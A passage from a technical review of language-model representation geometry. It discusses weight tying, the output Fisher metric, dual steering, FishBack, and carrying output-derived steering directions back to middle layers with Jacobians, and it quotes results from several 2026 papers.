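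To test whether the imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained another tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. If the gradients had otherwise stayed the same, this would have raised the input side's share from 30% to about 68%. After 10,000 steps, the table's similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but tiny. The table still looked much more like an output table, so the size of the gradients probably explains only a small part of the resemblance.

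Each of these results comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much they would vary between runs. The tied and untied OLMo models were also trained on different versions of the data, and GPT-Neo and Pythia come from different model families. The main effect has the same sign in both comparisons, which makes it more credible than if we had only one of them.

### Whether tying is worth it

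Lopardo and colleagues argue that tying makes the early layers less effective because their input vectors are shaped for prediction. At the input of OLMo-1B, the tuned lens's predictions differed from the model's final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers. They acknowledge that the later layers may compensate for this, in which case the mismatch might not worsen the model's predictions.

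In direct comparisons of small models, tied models have had lower *loss* than untied ones. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) compared a tied model with about 407 million parameters to an untied version with 611 million. The untied model finished with a slightly higher loss, 2.801 nats against 2.784, despite its extra parameters. But the gap had shrunk from 0.178 to 0.017 nats over 8.4 billion tokens of training, so the untied model might have caught up if trained on more data.

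Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, found smaller differences. Untying raised the loss by 0.009 nats in a model with 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one with 330 million. Two tied 142-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed had losses 0.008 nats apart, so these results show little except that untying didn't help.

Separate input and output vectors can still be useful if the input vectors are easier to learn. Batley and Saha replaced the input table with a compact learned function and kept a separate output table, which reduced the loss to 2.724 nats, well below the tied model's. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports a similar improvement when a model computes its input vectors from each token's spelling. The trouble with ordinary untying may therefore be that a second large table is hard to learn from limited data.

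Luo and colleagues instead gave the model two tables, each used for both input and output. The model averages the tables for its input. For its output, it computes a softmax from each table and mixes the two sets of probabilities. This lowered the loss in 11 of 12 comparisons. It would also make concepts harder to study, because each word has two output vectors and the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are no longer a linear function of the context vector.

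None of these studies trained tied and untied versions of the same model on the same data above a billion parameters, where Lopardo and colleagues recommend untying. Developers of open models have mostly followed that pattern:

| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 (small models) | Llama 3 |
| Gemma | Gemma, Gemma 3 | |
| SmolLM2 | 135M | |
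| OLMo | first OLMo-1B | OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, all sizes |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek-V3 |

### Why a tied model can still have two directions

Weight tying makes the input and output tables identical, but the embedding direction for gender describes how the context vector λ changes, which the model's layers compute.

In a tied model with no layers, the two directions would agree. Leaving aside normalisation, the context vector λ after "king" would be γ("king"), so replacing "king" with "queen" would move λ by γ("queen") − γ("king"). But such a model would predict text very poorly. The dot product is the same in either order, so "Obama" would get the same score after "Barack" as "Barack" would after "Obama". The model needs layers to give these pairs different scores, and with layers, replacing "king" with "queen" can move λ in a different direction from γ("queen") − γ("king").

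Suppose the four-word table belongs to a tied model with layers. The context vector must still move along (1, −1) to make a female next word more likely without changing the odds of French, because using the table for input as well doesn't change the softmax rule. If the layers learn to predict correctly, their context vectors will differ along (1, −1), and the two gender directions will disagree.

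Tying could still affect the agreement indirectly, by changing the table that training produces. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified setting, the word and context vectors align because training updates each based only on the other. In a tied model, the word vectors also receive gradients from their use as inputs, which could weaken that alignment.

### Does tying explain the Gemma result?

Ordinary cosines reflected the meanings of concepts fairly well in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B, and Park and colleagues suspected that this was because Gemma-2B ties its embedding and unembedding weights. If they are right, tying makes the two directions agree less. When two separable concepts have a large ordinary cosine, at least one condition for agreement has failed, and this happened in Gemma-2B.

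Some evidence supports their guess. Lopardo and colleagues cite Machina and Mercer (2024), who found that the untied Pythia models spread their representations more evenly across directions than tied models do. Uneven variance makes ordinary cosines unreliable and whitening useful. But Lopardo and colleagues' own results suggest that a tied table remains largely an output table. Even when they aligned the tables using only a rotation, which preserves all angles, the tied OLMo table had a similarity of 0.669 to the untied output table. So it isn't obvious that tying would distort the angles enough to explain the Gemma result.

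Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B also differ in size, training data and vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as LLaMA-2's, so it probably has many more rare ones. Batley and Saha note that token tables tend to develop uneven geometry when many tokens are rare. The larger vocabulary could therefore produce the same result even without tying.

The two OLMo-1B models would allow a fairer comparison, since they have the same architecture and differ mainly in weight tying and training data. Researchers could compute Park and colleagues' concept directions from each model's output table and compare the ordinary cosines. If tying is responsible, separable concepts should overlap more in the tied model.

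## Does steering at the output layer leave other words alone?

Steering at the output layer can leave the log-odds of every separable concept unchanged and still shift a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "ruler". Park and colleagues therefore correct their earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* by measuring the effects of steering in probabilities instead of log-odds.

Log-odds are also a misleading scale for the size of an effect. If two words are equally likely, raising the log-odds by 1 takes the favoured word from 50% to 73%. If the log-odds are already 5, the same increase takes it from 99.3% to 99.8%.

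### A word outside the pair

Take a vocabulary of three words with

γ("king") = (0, 0), γ("queen") = (1, 0), γ("friend") = (2, 1),

and a context with λ = (0, −3). "Friend" has no gender, so a push towards female words should leave its share alone. Each row after the first raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 0 to 4:

| | king | queen | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
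| After adding 4·(1, 0) | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |
| After adding 4·(1, −1.5) | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| After dual steering | 1.8% | 95.8% | 2.4% |

Adding the unembedding direction (1, 0) leaves "queen" less likely than before, because the score of "friend" rises twice as fast.

To find a better direction, we need to know how a small push δ changes each probability. To first order, the change in P(y) is

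P(y) · (δ·γ(y) − the average of δ·γ under the current prediction).

A word keeps its share, to first order, if its score rises by the probability-weighted average of all the rises. The push (1, 0) raises the three scores by 0, 1 and 2, with a weighted average of 0.54. "Friend" rises by 2, so it gains share. The push (1, −1.5) raises the scores by 0, 1 and 0.5, with a weighted average of 0.5. "Friend" now rises by 0.5, so its share stays the same to first order.

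The direction (1, −1.5) comes from a covariance matrix that weights each word by its current probability. In this context,

Cov[γ | λ] = [[0.297, 0.036], [0.036, 0.024]],

and multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse of this matrix gives a multiple of (1, −1.5). The matrix is called the *output Fisher metric*. It measures how far a small move Δλ shifts the whole prediction:

KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ+Δλ) ≈ ½ Δλᵀ Cov[γ | λ] Δλ.

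The right side is half the variance of the score changes under the current prediction. The corrected push therefore disturbs the prediction least among all small pushes that raise the gender log-odds by a given amount. The causal inner product has the same property when every word in the vocabulary has equal weight.

The correction works only near the starting point. Moving four units along (1, −1.5) cuts the probability of "friend" from 2.4% to 0.7%, because the covariance changes as the probabilities change. When "queen" is e⁴ times as likely as "king", the direction that leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged is about (1, −1.02).

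### Adding the probe in the dual space

*Dual steering*, the method that Park and colleagues propose, follows this curved path. Every context vector λ has a *dual coordinate*, the average unembedding vector under its prediction:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

To steer towards a concept with probe β_W, we look for a context vector λ_t whose dual coordinate satisfies

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ_W.

In the three-word example, φ(λ) = (P("queen") + 2P("friend"), P("friend")). Adding t·(1, 0) to φ(λ) leaves the second entry unchanged, so "friend" stays at exactly 2.4% and all the probability that "queen" gains comes from "king".

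Steering in the dual coordinate also resolves the type mismatch of adding an unembedding direction to a context vector. The dual coordinate is an average of unembedding vectors, so we can add a difference between unembedding vectors to it.

The two kinds of addition also give different results halfway between two contexts. Averaging two context vectors multiplies their predictions and rescales the result, which favours words that both contexts allow. In an image model, averaging the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favours a picture of a black-and-white dog. Averaging their dual coordinates instead gives roughly a mixture of the two predictions, so black dogs and white dogs are both likely.

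### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 assumes a perfect probe, one that satisfies P(W=1 | λ) = σ(β_W·λ + b) for every context vector λ. It concerns the vectors with β_W·λ = c, where c is a chosen target value. If one of them minimises KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), the divergence from the original prediction, then its dual coordinate is φ(λ₀) + tβ_W for some t.

The proof uses the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no change to λ that keeps the reading at c can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be perpendicular to all such changes and therefore parallel to β_W.

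This minimises the total change, whereas we want to minimise only the off-target change. The second half of the theorem therefore needs another assumption. Merge each counterfactual pair into a single item, so that "king" and "queen" become one entry while "friend" remains by itself, and call the resulting distribution Pᶻ. A prediction is *concept-factorisable* if every pair divides its probability between its two members in the same ratio. In that case,

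KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m·KL(Pᵂ_λ₀ ‖ Pᵂ_λ) + KL(Pᶻ_λ₀ ‖ Pᶻ_λ),

where Pᵂ is the split between male and female and m is the total probability of the pair words before steering. The probe reading fixes Pᵂ, so the first term is constant, and minimising the total also minimises the off-target term.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition as a requirement that the log-odds between the two words be the same for every pair. Ordinary text often violates it. In a letter by a woman married to a man, "husband" is much more likely than "wife" to follow "my", but "mother" and "father" may be equally likely. The theorem requires this equality at every vector with the target reading, so in effect all pairs must have the same difference vector. The 2023 definition of an unembedding direction let the differences vary in length.

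Plain addition solves a similar problem with the divergence reversed. If we use δ to read the dual coordinate and require δ·φ(λ) to reach some target, the vector that minimises KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀) is λ₀ + tδ. The reversed divergence weights the concept term by the probability of the pair words *after* steering, so moving probability out of the pairs shrinks that term. Park and colleagues attribute the leakage to unrelated words to this effect. In the three-word example with δ = (1, 0), the reading is P("queen") + 2P("friend"), so probability on "friend" counts twice as much towards the target as probability on "queen".

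### When the prediction is concentrated

We can't usually write down the λ that has a given dual coordinate, so Park and colleagues take many small steps. Since φ(λ + Δλ) ≈ φ(λ) + Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, each step solves

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ_W,

where ε is small, and then recomputes the covariance.

This equation may have no solution. If a context gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance is nonzero only along the difference between their unembedding vectors, and no Δλ produces a change in the gender direction. A dual coordinate is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, so it can't leave the region they enclose, and a concentrated prediction puts it at the edge. Park and colleagues report that this happens often. This limits the method's usefulness, since we are most likely to want to steer when the model gives high probability to the wrong value.

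Their algorithm therefore adds a small multiple of the identity matrix:

1. Compute Cov[γ | λ] at the current λ.
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β_W.
3. Move λ a fixed distance along v, and repeat.

When the covariance is zero along β_W, step 2 gives v = β_W/α, which is plain addition. The first steps spread probability over more words. Once some female words become likely enough to affect the covariance, the correction takes effect. The guarantee about other words doesn't apply to these first steps.

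The added term also makes the result depend on the model's arbitrary coordinates again. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested a step of the same form. Transforming the added matrix along with the coordinates reproduced the original direction to within 10⁻¹², but resetting the matrix to the identity in the new coordinates changed the direction by an amount comparable to its own size.

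Each step also takes a lot of computation, because the language model in Park and colleagues' tests has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. They therefore use only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step and solve the equation iteratively instead of inverting the matrix.

### The fixed recipe as a first step

The earlier recipe from Park and colleagues, which multiplies γ_W by the inverse of the vocabulary covariance, follows from dual steering in one special case. At λ = 0 every score is zero, so the softmax gives every word the same probability. The covariance under the prediction is then the covariance of the vocabulary with equal weights:

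Cov[γ | λ=0] = Cov(γ).

If we use the unembedding direction γ_W as the probe, the dual step solves Cov(γ)Δλ = εγ_W, which gives

Δλ = ε Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

So the fixed recipe is the first dual step from a uniform prediction. Steering with it applies that step in every context, however far the model's prediction is from uniform.

For the three words, the recipe gives (6, −9), which points along (1, −1.5). This is also the first dual step at λ = (0, −3), because in this example the direction depends only on the odds of "queen" against "king", and they are even in both cases. The two methods differ in a context that strongly favours "king", such as λ = (−4, 4.3). Here is what happens if we make the two words equally likely:

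| | king | queen | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95.9% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Plain addition, 4·(1, 0) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Fixed recipe, 4·(1, −1.5) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 8.4% |
| Dual steering | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |

The recipe removes most of the leak but not all of it.

The two papers also define leaving a concept alone differently. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "king", "queen" and "roi", with γ("roi") = (1, 1). Dual steering along (1, 0) keeps the probability of "roi" constant while "king" becomes less likely, so the log-odds of "roi" against "king" rise. This is a side effect on language under the 2023 definition, but it is correct under the 2026 definition, which treats "roi" as a neutral word because its partner "reine" is not in the vocabulary. The 2023 definition would be more useful if we wanted every male word, including the French one, to become less likely.

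### Tests on words and images

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with three verb concepts, such as verb⇒third-person ("maintain", "maintains"), and with English⇒French. They used over 300 word pairs and took their contexts from C4, a large collection of web text. In each context, the three most likely next words had to be on the same side of the concept and together have at least 70% of the probability. The tests therefore don't cover contexts where the concept barely matters.

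They also used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Its softmax runs over a collection of images instead of words, so each image has a vector γ and each caption a vector λ. A photo of a cat with a bicycle and one of a dog with a bicycle form a pair for cat⇒dog. A photo of a cat and a dog together isn't in such a pair, so steering should leave its probability unchanged.

Three measures tracked off-target change as the concept's probability rose towards 1:

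1. The total probability of the pair words should stay constant, since steering should move probability only within pairs.
2. The KL divergence between Pᶻ before and after steering should stay near zero.
3. The ranking of the items in Pᶻ should not change. This measure takes the difference in 1/rank for each item and weights it by the item's original probability, so a fall from first to second place counts for much more than one from 100th to 101st.

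Plain addition and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering did better on all three off-target measures, for English⇒French in Gemma and for yellow⇒green and carrot⇒broccoli in MetaCLIP-2. In one Gemma example, where the context ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", plain addition towards the third person gave a lot of probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat", plain addition towards "dog" made the photo of both animals the top result partway through.

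These main comparisons favour dual steering through their choice of concept direction. Park and colleagues computed two directions for each concept: the average difference between context vectors, and the average difference between their dual coordinates. The main results use the second, which creates a type mismatch for plain addition. The first would suit plain addition better.

Plain addition did much better with that direction. For several concepts it kept the total probability of the pair words steady and the off-target divergence low, although the ranking of the other words could still change considerably. Dual steering was still better overall with either direction. The experiments compare dual steering only with plain addition, so they don't show how much it would improve on the fixed recipe.

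The probes also failed to meet the theorem's first assumption, because a given probe reading didn't correspond to one fixed concept probability. At the same reading, vectors produced by dual steering usually had a lower concept probability than real contexts did. The theorem therefore can't fully explain the good results.

### When plain addition is enough

Plain addition leaves other words alone when the total probability of the pair words stays constant throughout the addition. Park and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient: nearly all the probability starts on pair words, and the direction raises the score of every pair word more than that of any neutral word. The three-word example meets the first condition but fails the second, because (1, 0) raises the score of "friend" by 2 and that of "queen" by only 1.

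The effect also depends on the steering strength. If we add s·(1, 0) in that example, the probability of "queen" rises from 49% to a peak of 69% at s = 1.5, then falls to 27% at s = 4. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this rise and fall is typical in a simplified model. They assume that each concept is a separate set of words, that training has fitted the data perfectly, and that the steering vector is the difference between average context vectors with and without the concept. As the strength increases, most words' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. Words outside the target concept peak earlier, so at some strengths their probabilities are falling while those of the target words are still rising.

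Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on the few words whose log-probability differs most, on average, between contexts with and without the concept. So even a well-chosen direction eventually removes the variety within the concept. A strong push towards female words, for example, might leave only "queen". Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments on eleven language models supported their predictions. Dual steering has the same problem. Park and colleagues stopped each run when the concept's probability reached 0.9999, because beyond that point both methods usually put all the probability on a single token.

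### The metric as a penalty and a predictor

The output Fisher metric is useful even without a word-pair concept. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, search for vectors to add just before the output table so that a separate scoring model rates the response more highly. They subtract a penalty of ½uᵀFu for each added vector u, where F is the metric averaged over unsteered responses. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they compared this penalty with several alternatives. The KL divergence is in nats, summed over a response of up to 512 tokens:

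| Method | Best reward | KL from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| Output Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the vectors' squared length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by more than two-thirds and slightly raised the reward compared with no penalty. The comparison with the squared-length penalty is less informative, because that penalty was so strong that it prevented almost all steering. A fair test would adjust the penalties until both methods caused the same divergence and then compare the rewards. Oddly, penalising the divergence directly worked worse than penalising an approximation to it, and Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause.

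Their analysis also covers the effects of steering beyond the next word. Once steering changes "father" to "mother", the new word becomes part of the context for everything that follows. They prove that their penalty still has the right gradient for the divergence of the whole response, to first order in the size of the added vectors. This guarantee does not extend to large vectors.

Picozzi tested whether the metric correctly predicts the effect of a small push. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi applied the pushes before the last layer, where the metric also has to include the effects of the layers between the push and the output.

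He then measured how much more disturbance plain addition causes than the corrected direction for the same intended change. The metric predicts the ratio of the two disturbances before any steering. Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio was 0.967 times the prediction. The prediction became less accurate as the pushes grew. At the three sizes he tested, from smallest to largest, the corrected direction's average advantage was 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted one.

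The correction also helped most in the early and middle layers, and its advantage shrank towards the output. Dual steering acts at the output, where Picozzi's results suggest that correcting plain addition helps least.

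## Do output-derived directions steer when added in middle layers?

Researchers usually steer language models by adding vectors in the middle of the network, many layers before the softmax. The guarantees for the output layer don't automatically hold there, because later layers can change a vector before it reaches the output. For example, γ("queen") − γ("king") may no longer favour female words when added at layer 15, depending on how later layers transform it.

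### What later layers do to an added vector

If we add a vector δ to the residual stream h just before a layer that computes F(h), the stream just after that layer changes by

δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)].

The first term is an exact copy of δ, which reaches the last layer unchanged because layers only add to the stream. The term in brackets is the change in the layer's output, which can point in any direction. For example, a push towards a plural subject might cause a later layer to add a push towards a plural verb. The next layer responds to both the copy and whatever earlier layers have added.

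The copy stays at the token position where we put it, so it directly affects only the next-word prediction at that position. Attention layers can pass the change on to later positions, but only after transforming it.

The final normalisation then divides the stream by its length. If δ has length 10 and the stream has grown to length 500 by the last layer, the copy is about 2% as long as the stream. A change that points along the stream has no effect, because lengthening a vector doesn't alter its normalised version.

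### Carrying a direction between layers

For a small δ, the context embedding λ changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to the middle-layer vector h. Suppose only two layers remain, with derivatives B₁ and B₂. Leaving normalisation aside,

J = (I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁.

The identity matrix I represents the direct copy, B₁ and B₂ represent the layers' individual responses, and B₂B₁ represents the upper layer's response to the lower layer's output. With 20 layers left, the same expansion has about a million terms, only one of which is the direct copy.

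If β is a probe for gender at the output, δ changes its reading by

β·(Jδ) = (Jᵀβ)·δ.

The same measurement at the middle layer is therefore Jᵀβ. J maps displacements forwards through the later layers, so its transpose maps measurements back through them. Computing Jᵀβ takes a single backward pass through those layers.

In the four-word model from earlier, (1, 0) reads gender, (1, 1) reads language, and (1, −1) changes gender without changing language. Suppose the later layers swap the two coordinates, so that J = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. If we add (1, −1) in a middle layer, it reaches the last layer as (−1, 1) and makes the output more male. The original (1, −1) is still carried forward, but the layers in between add (−2, 2) to it.

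| Vector added midway | Arrives as | Change in log-odds of female | Change in log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding direction, (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
| Embedding direction, (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Unembedding direction carried back with Jᵀ, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Embedding direction carried back with J⁻¹, (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the raw unembedding direction makes French more likely and does not change gender. Mapping the direction back with Jᵀ before adding it corrects the effect on gender. To first order, this works for any J, because adding Jᵀβ changes the reading by the squared length of Jᵀβ, which can't be negative. Adding β itself changes the reading by β·(Jβ), which can have either sign.

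But adding the transported direction still raises French as much as it raises gender, because the direction is a way to measure gender and we are using it as a displacement. Park and colleagues describe the same mismatch at the output. To change gender without changing French, we need to find a displacement that does so at the output and carry it back with J⁻¹.

### A corrected direction for middle layers

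Wang and colleagues developed FishBack to make this correction at any layer. A push δ arrives as Jδ, so it disturbs the prediction by about

½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ,

where H is the output Fisher metric. Among all pushes that change the probe reading by a given amount, the one that disturbs the prediction least points along G⁻¹Jᵀβ. If J is invertible, this equals J⁻¹H⁻¹β, which arrives at the output as H⁻¹β, the first step of dual steering. In the four-word model, starting from a prediction that gives every word the same probability, the result is a push along (−1, 1), as in the last row of the table.

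In real models, G is hard to invert because the output responds strongly to very few directions. Wang and colleagues estimate that there are effectively three to six of these, out of 4,096, in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G, as dual steering does with H.

They also fix how much of each step lies along Jᵀβ. In the two larger models, every step is at 60 degrees to Jᵀβ, and G determines only the part perpendicular to Jᵀβ. Without this rule, some steps would barely change the concept. With it, the tested steps are not exactly the optimal ones from the theorem.

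The tests cover three verb concepts: third person ("run", "runs"), progressive ("run", "running") and past tense ("run", "ran"). Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11, Llama-3-8B at layers 8, 16 and 24, and Qwen3-8B at layers 6, 18 and 27. In each context, they steered until the target forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability on the pair words. They then compared the off-target KL divergence of different methods at the same percentage. The table gives the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, leaving out layers 24 and 27:

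| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Jᵀβ without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Difference between average activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Best of the five standard methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with plain Jᵀβ isolates the effect of the metric, because the two methods differ only in the sideways part of each step. It confirms that carrying a probe back to the right layer isn't enough to avoid side effects. The advantage over plain Jᵀβ mostly disappeared at layers 24 and 27, about three-quarters of the way up, where only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. At the earlier layers of the same two models, 58 of 71 were significant. But in GPT-2 Small, the advantage persisted at layer 11.

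The measure of off-target change can miss large increases in the probability of off-target words. Wang and colleagues take the words outside the concept pairs, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compare this distribution before and after steering. In the example with "king", "queen" and "friend", plain addition raised "friend" from 2.4% to 72.7%. This measure would show no change, because "friend" is the only word outside the pair and so has 100% of the rescaled distribution before and after steering.

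In their own decomposition, total off-target change also includes probability moving between pair words and other words, and probability moving from one pair to another. The rescaled measure leaves out both. It has a weight of at most 0.3 in the total, because they selected contexts in which the three most likely words all belonged to pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. Yet they call it the dominant part, on the grounds that pair words have little of the probability in those contexts. FishBack may well reduce the other two parts too, but these ratios don't measure them.

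### The output metric in the wrong place

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested using H from the output, unchanged, at a middle layer. They started from Jᵀβ in every case and corrected it with H, with G or not at all. In the four-word model, correcting with H instead of G gives a push along (−1, 2). This push becomes (2, −1) at the output, which raises the log-odds of French half as much as those of female.

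The next table shows the off-target divergence with H divided by that with G. The main comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached all four target percentages. The last column includes every case in which both reached the one target being compared, but the appendix doesn't report these figures for GPT-2 Small.

| Model | Layer | Ratio, all four targets | Cases | Ratio, one target |
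|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 1.35 | 108 | |
| | 6 | 1.62 | 121 | |
| | 9 | 2.72 | 109 | |
| | 11 | 2.60 | 86 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.98 | 18 | 1.11 |
| | 16 | 1.16 | 5 | 2.60 |
| | 24 | 1.33 | 5 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.41 | 22 | 1.52 |
| | 18 | 1.98 | 12 | 1.91 |
| | 27 | 3.56 | 13 | 2.45 |

For GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, G did better at every layer, by factors of 1.35 to 3.56 in the main comparison, all statistically significant. The Llama-3-8B results are inconclusive. At layer 8, the ratio was 0.98 and G did better in only 8 of 18 cases, although the appendix's summary says that G caused less distortion "in every cell measured". With the looser requirement, only 3 of 36 separate tests on Llama were significant.

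The samples for the larger models are small because steering with H often failed, reaching 22–37% of the targets on Llama-3-8B and 13–20% on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues compare this with 98–100% for G. That agrees with their other results for Llama, but elsewhere in the paper they give FishBack's rate on Qwen3-8B as only 68–75%, which is still far above the rate for H.

They explain the failure by showing that correcting Jᵀβ with H hardly changed its direction at the early and middle layers of the two larger models, where the median cosine between the corrected and uncorrected directions was 0.95. This is probably because H is large only along the few directions that matter for the current prediction at the output. If Jᵀβ lies mostly outside them, the added identity matrix dominates, and the correction mostly rescales the vector.

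However, that cosine describes the direction before the procedure fixes its angle to Jᵀβ. At a cosine of 0.95, the part perpendicular to Jᵀβ is about a third as long as the part along it. The procedure then stretches the perpendicular part to about 1.7 times the length of the part along Jᵀβ. The pushes that Wang and colleagues added were therefore far from the uncorrected direction, and much of each push was the stretched perpendicular part. The direction from G needed less stretching because its cosine with Jᵀβ was about 0.7. This difference may account for some of the missed targets.

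The ratio also tends to grow towards the output. We would expect it to shrink, because fewer layers remain to change the coordinates and H should become a better substitute for G. Wang and colleagues do not explain this.

These experiments also don't show how a raw output direction performs in a middle layer. Every version, including the one without a metric, started from the transported probe Jᵀβ rather than from β itself.

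### Adding output weights at each depth

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added output-derived directions at each depth. Their models answered a request by calling one of 15 tools, such as a weather or news tool. To switch the call from one tool to another, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over a few example requests for each tool, then used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. They compared it with an *output direction* of the same length, built from the output weights of the tool names.

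Near the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many of the 210 tool pairs as the steering direction. In the middle layers, the steering direction switched more pairs in all three models examined closely. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B tie their input and output tables, while Llama 3.1 8B doesn't, so tying doesn't seem to remove the difference.

Wu and colleagues then removed from the steering direction any component along the output directions of the 15 tools. At the layers where steering had its largest lead, 92–100% of the successful switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. Steering therefore depends almost entirely on the output-aligned part at the end of the network, but very little on it in the middle.

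They chose the layers with the largest lead using the same requests they evaluated, which may exaggerate the lead, although it persisted with a different held-out request. At their standard strength, steering also worked better at the last layer than at these middle layers. They added the output direction without carrying it back through J, and it may have done worse in the middle layers because the coordinates there are different, even if the tool names contain the right information.

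The same study shows how steering can make a word more likely without changing what the model does. Four of the tools have names beginning with "get", including get_weather and get_news. If a user asks about the weather and we steer towards get_news at the last layer, "get" becomes more likely, but the model was going to write "get" anyway. It then computes the next token from the unedited prompt and finishes the name as get_weather.

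Last-layer steering never switched any of the eight main models between two of these four tools. When the request was for one of the other 11 tools, steering could switch the model to at most one of the four, the one whose name it completes after "get". Last-layer steering can therefore work for at most 165 of the 210 pairs, and it worked for 161 to 163 of them in the three strongest models.

A push in a middle layer can affect more than the next word, because attention in the layers above can pass the change on to later tokens. How well this works depends heavily on the model. With a stronger push at the layer where steering had its largest lead, Gemma switched between "get" tools in 24 of 36 trials, while Llama switched in only 2 and Qwen in none. The researchers didn't test random vectors at that strength.

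An older experiment also used token vectors without transforming them. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added the difference between the input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20. This changed how angry the text was very little, if at all. A steering vector taken just before layer 2 had a much larger effect, though still less than one taken from layer 20.

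Turner and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so their vector was probably also a difference between unembedding vectors. They concluded that the early layers contribute most to building a useful steering vector. But the residual stream has a much smaller norm in the early layers than at layer 20, so the added vector may have been too small.

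### Carrying word vectors back with an average Jacobian

The Jacobian lens adds the transport step that these tests lack. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) average the Jacobian J over a thousand prompts, and over effects on the current and all later token positions. This gives one matrix J̄ per layer, and a token with unembedding vector γ gets the middle-layer vector J̄ᵀγ. The logit lens uses γ itself, so comparing the two lenses also compares transported unembedding vectors with raw ones.

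In Claude Sonnet 4.5, raw unembedding vectors were nearly at right angles to their transported versions in the first third of the network. A little past the middle, the average cosine between them reached about 0.7, so they typically still pointed about 45 degrees apart. The average cosine approached 1 in the last few layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested both transported and raw vectors on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one, the model has to work out "Mars" before answering "red". Removing the transported vector for the intermediate word from the residual stream changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the raw one. This shows that the transported vectors matter more to the output, but not that they can change it as intended.

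The swap experiment is more informative. It measures how much of the hidden state lies along the vectors for two words, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For example, "Mars" might be swapped for "Neptune". If the swap only made the word "Neptune" more likely, the model might answer "Neptune", but a successful swap makes it answer "blue", Neptune's color. At all three model sizes, swaps along transported vectors produced the implied answer substantially more often than swaps along raw vectors. This is good evidence that transported word vectors can change a model's reasoning and that they work better than raw ones.

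A transported vector does not always make the model write its word immediately. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues injected the vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message. The injection had little effect on most of the reply, but when the model came to name a thought that someone might have implanted, it named lightning.

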